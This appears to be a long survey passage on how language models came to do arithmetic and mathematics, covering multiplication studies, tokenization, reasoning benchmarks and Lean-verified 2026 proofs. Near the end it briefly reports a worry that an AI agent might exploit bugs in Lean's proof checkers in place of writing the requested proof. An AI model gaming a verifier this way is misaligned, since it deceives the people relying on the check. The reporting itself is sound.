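Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit products. The network that scored less than 1% had the same architecture as the one that scored 100%, so it could have held the same weights, but standard training did not find them. The University of Chicago's news article about this research, *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, instead attributes the failure to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve intermediate results. It also describes the model as stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales", but Bai and colleagues tried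 only two sizes of network on one set of data. The 29% that Deng and colleagues got from standard training, with a pretrained model and ten times as many examples, suggests that more data or a better starting point helps somewhat.

Standard training can succeed completely when the numbers are written differently. Shen and colleagues trained a network about the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 problems and their answers, with numbers of one to five digits. In the ordinary format, it got 8% of four-digit by four-digit products right. Writing the answer in reverse alone raised this to 28%, and adding zeros to make all numbers the same length alone raised it to 73%. With both changes, it reached 100%. In a larger experiment with both changes, the network was almost perfect on products up to twelve digits by twelve and got 84% right at fifteen by fifteen.

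The failed network of Bai and colleagues also wrote the units digit first and worked with numbers that were all the same length, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues used a bigger network, many more passes through the data and a large share of short problems. The short problems may have helped the network start learning, as easy examples did in the experiments of Ran-Milo and colleagues, but the two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered.

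Satariyan and colleagues greatly improved multiplication by putting a space between digits. They trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit problems, with answers in the usual order and no working. They trained only one network without spaces, and it got 1% of products right. The three trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78%. They suggest that each space gives the network a column where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one, but they did not test this against other explanations.

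A space contains no intermediate result, and filler of this kind did not help at all in the rearrangement task of He and colleagues. Multiplication differs because its partial products do not depend on one another, so extra columns can help even though they don't allow a longer chain of steps.

The networks trained with spaces also appear to represent the carry. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the internal vector at the space before a middle digit with the vector from another problem, usually one with the same sₖ but a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the other carry would have produced. This counts against the idea that a language model trained on examples can only compare new problems with old ones. However, Marcus asked for a representation of multiplication that works for numbers of any length, and these networks handled only the four-digit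 problems they had trained on.

A model can do only so much of the working internally. Deng and colleagues could not train GPT-2 Small to do all the working internally when multiplying two eleven-digit numbers. It did best when it still wrote out some of the steps, getting more than 70% of the products right at four times the speed of writing out every step.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without writing out any reasoning, but even the leading models fail at five-digit ones. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every answer right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers, so they probably did not answer at once.

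## How long arithmetic became mostly exact

When sanand0 first ran the informal multiplication test in May 2025, no model got the product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 right. In June 2026, three models got it right in all five attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models because the software rounded the expected answer in the first run and may have marked a correct reply wrong. But larger and more careful tests also suggest that models have improved. The best current models get most long sums and products exactly right if they can write out their working, and several separate changes led to this improvement.

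### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write the steps of long addition in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives a 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives an 8 and a carry of 0, and then the answer, 86. Each forward pass needs only two digits and a carry that is already in the text. Nye and colleagues hoped that writing each carry as a 0 or a 1 would keep small inaccuracies from building up, since the vector that represents a carry inside the network can be slightly off.

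Researchers trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out steps learned to add, while those that answered directly failed at every size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models that wrote out steps improved steadily as they got bigger, while the direct models failed completely.

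A scratchpad helps only if the model can carry out its steps. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* compares ways of writing out division for a very small model. In the first format, the model guessed large multiples of the divisor, and twenty times as much training raised its accuracy only to 8%. In the second, it worked out one digit of the result at a time, as in school long division. With this format and easier skills taught first, it got 86.7% of divisions right. Its accuracy was zero on four-digit operands, which it had not trained on.

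### Digit order and position

Reversing the digits of the answer makes addition easier for the same reason that a scratchpad does. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that writes the units digit first can compute each digit from one digit of each number and a carry of 0 or 1. With reversed answers, their small network's accuracy jumped from poor to good somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples.

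Other networks have not followed this pattern. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks that wrote sums in the usual order learned faster than networks that wrote them in reverse. The reverse-order networks still learned the highest digits first, even though they wrote the units first. Reversal makes a simple procedure available, but networks may still learn whichever correlations are easiest.

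Handling numbers longer than those in the training data is a different problem, related to position. A transformer gets each token's position from a position encoding, a signal that the designers build into the network. If no number in the training data has more than ten digits, the network can learn to look for matching digits at fixed places in the text, which fails when the numbers get longer. Shen and colleagues saw this in a network trained on written steps for sums of up to ten digits. Given longer numbers, it left out some digits and stopped after ten steps.

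They tried three remedies: putting random spaces between the characters so that networks could not rely on fixed positions, repeating the numbers more at each step, and adding a random component to the position encoding. With such changes and 120,000 examples, networks trained on ten-digit numbers could add numbers of only twelve digits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) combined random spaces with an "inductive scratchpad", which limits how much of the earlier working each new step can read. This also helped networks add longer numbers than they had trained on. Later work took the same idea much further, which made a guarantee possible.

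### How tokens divide numbers

GPT-5's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, divides a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People place commas from the right, so that each group stands for thousands or millions. When the grouping starts from the left, the place value of the first group changes with the length of the number, and here 123 stands for 123 ten-thousands. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. It also cites earlier work in which separators that forced grouping from the right made GPT-4 more accurate.

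Giving each digit its own token avoids the uneven groups, but the Gemini and Gemma models, which do this, misaligned numbers more often overall. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) instead gave every number a single token. The token's vector contains the 64 bits that computers normally use to store a decimal number. With this encoding, a network of 117 million parameters that answered without writing out intermediate steps reached 97.8% accuracy on multiplication, compared with 78.4% with one token per digit and 29.0% with ordinary tokens.

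The single-token encoding helped with multiplication only when the training schedule started with easy problems. Without that schedule, the single-token network did worse than the digit-by-digit one on a score that roughly measures how many leading digits are right.

### The same model with little and much reasoning

The remedies so far mostly come from small networks trained only on arithmetic. For commercial models, reinforcement learning made the largest difference. The reward depends on the final answer, so training favours longer written working when it leads to more right answers.

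Kreitner and colleagues measured how much this working helps by running the same models with reasoning turned up and with it turned down or off. They used 500 problems per task. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, could be negative or contain decimals, and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to 15 significant digits. The researchers prompted the models not to use calculators or code but could not check whether the closed models complied.

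| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, much reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, much reasoning | Tokens per product, much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

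GPT-5 went from the worst of the four models at multiplication with little reasoning to by far the best with much reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens than GPT-5 and still got fewer than half of the products right, while a smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, got 87.2% right with only 1,820 tokens per product. So accuracy must depend on how well a model uses its reasoning, not only on how much it does. Even at its highest setting, GPT-5 got only 46.8% of powers and roots right, using about 28,000 tokens on each, compared with 91.4% of divisions.

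Models have also become better at arithmetic without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on four-digit multiplication this way, a task that GPT-4 nearly always failed.

### Calculators and code

Commercial models often use a calculator or a short program for larger calculations, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026), but some errors remain. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually added the numbers with a few lines of Python. It was much more accurate than the models without code, but it still got some sums wrong, either because it did not run any code or because it miscopied the result. Kreitner and colleagues object to tools because the model has to recognise every calculation, write it out correctly and wait for the reply, and it cannot use the result within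 a forward pass. For most users, this loss of speed and convenience probably matters less than getting the right number.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 additions, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Even though a reply counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of them made some errors by 20 digits. Bie and colleagues do not say how much hidden reasoning each model was allowed, so their results are hard to compare with those of Kreitner and colleagues.

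Its main value is its analysis of the errors. Two kinds accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One kind is misalignment, in which the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. For example, moving 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gives 5679006 instead of 679011. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would almost never happen by chance. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one.

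The other kind of error involves a borderline carry. In 364 + 238, the tens column totals 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, just enough to carry. A model that misses the carry writes 502 instead of 602. The reverse mistake is to carry from a column that totals 9. A model that writes the hundreds digit first must predict the carry before writing the lower digits, and a total of 9 or 10 leaves the least room for error. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers.

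Bie and colleagues then asked whether one borderline carry affects the next. If a model gets each one wrong with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, LeCun's formula applies with carries in place of tokens, and a sum with *n* borderline carries is right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts.

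In this version, the exponent is the number of difficult columns, roughly one in five. A model can write dozens of digits with almost no risk of error, and most of the risk is at a few points.

Multiplication does not show the same pattern. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on multiplying numbers of up to three digits by four digits, and required them to answer immediately. The models got between 25% and 61% of the problems right. They did worse on problems with more carries, but their errors did not cluster around borderline carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Models from other families did not show this effect, so it may not extend beyond the Qwen models.

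### Sums of 1,000 digits

For the most demanding recent comparison, reported in *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems on 31 October 2026. The problems were 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits per number. The leading models ran at a high reasoning setting with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and each had one attempt per problem. Mohsenvand had fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance.

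| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |

Many of the failures at 1,000 digits came from the token limit. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in 9 of its 13 errors, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 17 of its 18 on the longest sums. Both might have done better with a higher limit. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit every time, and their wrong answers looked just like their right ones. Some were off by a single digit, and one was off by 637 digits. With one attempt per problem, the difference between 217 and 216 is too small to be meaningful.

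Marcus's claim that language models on their own remain stuck does not fit these results. Four models correctly multiplied all 20 test pairs of 20-digit numbers, and there are far too many such pairs for a model to have memorised their products.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from tests of only slightly older models. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, this gives 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros give 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros give 100. By their estimates, accuracy fell to 50% at a difficulty of about 69 for GPT-5.4 and about 70 for Grok 4.20, just above the difficulty of multiplying two four-digit numbers. Above 100, many models got almost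 nothing right.

The models received the same problems as numerals, words, pictures and speech. They read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so the failures came from the calculation.

Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100. In a further test, its accuracy began to fall only at around 360, roughly the difficulty of multiplying two 10-digit numbers. A typical product of two 20-digit numbers in Mohsenvand's comparison has a difficulty of about 1,450. Gemini also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took more than an hour on a set that they finished in minutes.

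Balter and colleagues do not give the reasoning settings of the models they tested. GPT-5.4 can run with reasoning turned off, and its scores resemble those of a model that answers with little or no working. The token counts also suggest this. The two studies therefore probably disagree because their models wrote out very different amounts of working, though they also tested different generations of models. Running the newer models on Balter and colleagues' benchmark with reasoning on and off would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

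### High accuracy and a guarantee

A score of 120 out of 120 on products is strong evidence of a low error rate, but a model that got 2.5% of such products wrong would still score 120 about one time in twenty. The score is also weak evidence of accuracy on numbers longer than 20 digits. People trust a calculator, by contrast, because its designers can show from how it works that it gives the right answer for every input it accepts.

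Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, offers a guarantee of this sort for a neural network. Sketchpad keeps the digits in a grid of cells outside the network. At each step, an ordinary program shows the network a picture of three cells, usually one column of the calculation, and the name of the operation. The network responds with a digit, a carry and what to do next. The program writes this in the grid and moves to another column. The network's only information about earlier steps is what the three cells contain.

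For addition, one cell holds a carry or a blank, and the other two each hold a digit or a blank, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. Even a million-digit sum contains no others. All the operations together need 2,446 pictures. Mohsenvand took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that got 23 of the 220 problems right by itself, and trained an add-on for it until it answered all 2,446 pictures correctly. The resulting system got all 220 problems right.

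Mohsenvand's first theorem shows why checking these pictures is enough. If the sheet is correct after a given step, the program shows the network the same picture it would in a perfect calculation, and the network is known to answer that picture correctly. The sheet is therefore correct after the next step too, and after every later one, however long the numbers are.

The second theorem shows that no finite set of tests can do the same for a model that reads its earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. The proof constructs a network that passes any given set of tests and fails later. Its task is to keep repeating a state that never changes. One part of the network gives the correct state a lead of *R* over the wrong one. Another part, a single attention head, adds this amount to the score of the wrong state:

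4*Rk* / (*S* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens after the first, *k* is how many of them are input symbols, and *S* is a fixed number. *S* keeps the amount small while the text is short. As the text grows, about half of the tokens are input symbols, so the amount approaches 2*R* and overtakes the lead. If the longest test has *M* tokens, setting *S* to 3*M* + 5 delays the failure until the text is longer than any test. If someone then adds longer tests, a network with a larger *S* delays the failure past those too.

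Test scores alone cannot rule out such a head in GPT-6.1 Sol, though this does not mean that the model contains one. Mohsenvand also proves that a model which reads its earlier steps is always right if those steps never shift a score by more than a certain amount. Showing that a real model meets this condition would require analysing its weights, and more test problems would not help.

A third theorem covers rounding, which makes the same network give slightly different scores on different hardware. On Mohsenvand's laptop, the right token scored at least 3.02 higher than any other token on every picture. That order cannot reverse if each score changes by less than 1.51, even if the right token's score falls and another's rises. The largest change Mohsenvand measured when the laptop processed several pictures at once was 1.09. Compressing an earlier version of the add-on to 4 bits per number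 had turned a lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9, so the check has to use the version and device that people will use.

The proof checker Lean has verified all three theorems, but not the ordinary program that lays out the sheet and moves from column to column, so Sketchpad's guarantee holds only if that program is correct. The guarantee also applies only after the problem is on the sheet. A version of the model trained for conversation wrote down the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems, though the arithmetic that followed contained no errors.

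## From school word problems to research proofs

To solve a word problem, you first have to work out which arithmetic to do. Critics who said that language models could not do mathematics usually meant that the models could not manage this step or the longer arguments that build on it. The first large benchmarks, published in 2021, supported this criticism.

### The first scores and the forecasts

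GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take between two and eight steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on most of them and tested it on the rest. Even with a calculator doing the arithmetic, the largest version solved only about a third. When they sampled 100 solutions per problem and had a second network pick the most promising one, the score rose to about 55%. A small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

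The MATH benchmark, from the same year, contains 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best model got 6.9% right. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that building bigger models would be impractical and that the field probably needed new algorithms.

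In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create the MATH dataset, paid forecasters to predict the best score on it over the next four years. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by training an existing model further on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the formulas intact. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It wrote out its working and got 33.6% right with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised the score to 50.3%. The extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters had assumed that only the size of the model would change, but most of the gain came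 from other changes.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

By 2024 the leading models solved more than 90% of GSM8K, and critics suspected that the models had seen the problems, or similar ones, in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*, which became the most prominent sceptical experiment. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. They then tested more than 20 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

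Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding steps to the problem lowered them even more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

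Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart, which is more than Mirzadeh and colleagues saw. Ivanova and colleagues also argued that, for most of the models individually, the average drop could be due to chance, and that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the old and the new problems.

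Chance cannot explain the results of the other part of the experiment, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added details that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the small ones and answered 185. With such details added, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for one small model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

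The meaning of these drops is less clear. School problems rarely contain useless details, so a solver has some reason to think every number matters, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the problems for comparison. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already found that models did better when prompted to ignore irrelevant information. Still, a model that subtracts small kiwis from a count of kiwis has misread the situation, whatever the reason.

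Reasoning models handled the extra steps better, and o1-preview still got about 94% right with two more clauses per problem. They did worse on harder variations. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered competition problems so that the original method no longer worked, and o1-mini's score fell by 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by 12.9. Some models kept applying the original method. Since a model may have seen a problem close to the altered one, unpublished problems make a better test, and by 2025 researchers had plenty of results on those.

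### Rewards, votes and proof checkers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows unusually clearly what reinforcement learning contributes. To train one model, R1-Zero, the researchers started with a network that had only learned to predict text. They gave it no worked solutions and rewarded it only for right answers and for following a set format. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although the researchers did not reward length.

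Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score further, to 86.7%. This method can work even if most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right number and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right number is usually the most common answer.

Proofs are harder for models than numerical answers. Two sound proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so a model cannot choose among its attempts by majority vote, and rewarding it for the final number does not teach it to justify that number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks and the other models less than 5%, although several of them did well in competitions that require only numerical answers.

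One remedy is to write proofs in a language that a program can check, the best known of which is Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author states what "even" means, writes the numbers as 2*x* and 2*y*, and shows that 2*x* + 2*y* = 2(*x* + *y*). Lean accepts that equation only because somebody has already proved the distributive law from more basic definitions. Every step has to pass a check by a small component called the kernel. Authors can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that each addition to the library makes later work easier, using the example of a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem.

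Lean is therefore a verifier for mathematics, and developers can use its results as rewards in training. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, having it try to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets the world's best school pupils six new problems a year, worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

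At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. It worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model working without tools or internet access. OpenAI had not entered officially, so three former medallists graded its model's proofs. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

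These results count against Marcus's claim about language models "on their own" more directly than AlphaProof's did, because the models produced their solutions without a proof checker or calculator. Publicly available models did worse, however. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave them the same problems, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

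### Research results in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a contestant should be able to find in an afternoon, while research problems may have withstood decades of effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Many more results followed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant ones in a single OpenAI release in October.

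Some of these results are less certain than others. In notes to its collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". Its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, does have a Lean version. OpenAI published both later in October and described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

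On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Travelling along the edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite corner takes three edges, so the cube's diameter is 3. The original Hirsch conjecture held that a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the limit only slightly. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* always gives an upper limit on the diameter.

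OpenAI's model proved that none does. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration on this problem in 2010. The same OpenAI release settled the sunflower conjecture, the subject of a second collaboration Kalai ran in 2015.

In its textbook form, the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimization, walks along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that this form can need more steps than any polynomial allows. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects little practical effect, since working versions of the method behave differently from the textbook one. Huiberts also passes on an AI's reading of the proof, according to which the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.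 Huiberts had not read the proof and believed it because it had a Lean certificate.

It is hard to say how much people contributed to this result. OpenAI did not disclose the prompts, computing time or amount of human steering, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). Much more is known about the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

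### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they can be written as

∂**u**/∂t + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∆**u** + **f**

where **u** is the velocity, *p* the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and **f** an outside force, with the further condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. Its official description has four versions, any of which would settle the problem. A and B state that the flow stays smooth when no force acts on it. C and D state that it can break down, and they allow a smooth force.

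On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of versions C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit in a finite time. Several terms in the equation grow enormous near the vortex, but they cancel so precisely that the applied force stays smooth. Versions C and D allow a breakdown under an applied force, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether such a breakdown meets the prize's terms.

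The staff chose the problems and organised the search. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove smoothness and others tried to disprove it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

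Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and all the work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

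The agents found the argument, and people chose which problem to work on and which results to share. Because the system had tools, its proof is weaker evidence than the 2025 Olympiad of what a model can do alone, but much stronger evidence of what a system built around language models can do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof well above any earlier one by an AI model, and said that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it.

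The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that the two were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Checking a proof in Lean cannot show where its ideas came from.

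Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied on Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that they released three results in September and held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished. In November they announced a stronger solution of Navier–Stokes, with no outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers where the function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a simple estimate. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

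In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result. Scientific American wrote at the time that the main problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

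In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published no ordinary paper, only a Lean library of 17 million lines. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

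No one could referee such a proof by reading it, so the check had to rest on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and got the same exported proof.
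- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the library was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The third check guards against a proof that is valid but proves something slightly different from what its title states, for instance because an author has changed a definition without saying so. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a library of 175,187 modules whose main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, checked nearly 1.5 million declarations in a little over three minutes.

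Several checkers were necessary because any one of them might contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote the con-leche checker, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that there was a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

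So the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians do not yet have the understanding they hoped a proof would give them. They valued the problem partly because they expected its solution to need new ideas, and Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains any. Mathematicians are also working through a separate 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

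### Simple problems that models still got wrong

A blog post from February 2026, Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)*, contains a puzzle that a patient pupil could solve. The letters stand for digits, which may repeat, A is not zero, and

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320

Adding up the columns gives 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E = 20,320. The total and every term except 5E are multiples of 20, so E must be 0, 4 or 8. Trying each value gives seven solutions: 14754, 15078, 15080, 15104, 20078, 20080 and 20104. The free version of ChatGPT took the right approach but missed some of the solutions.

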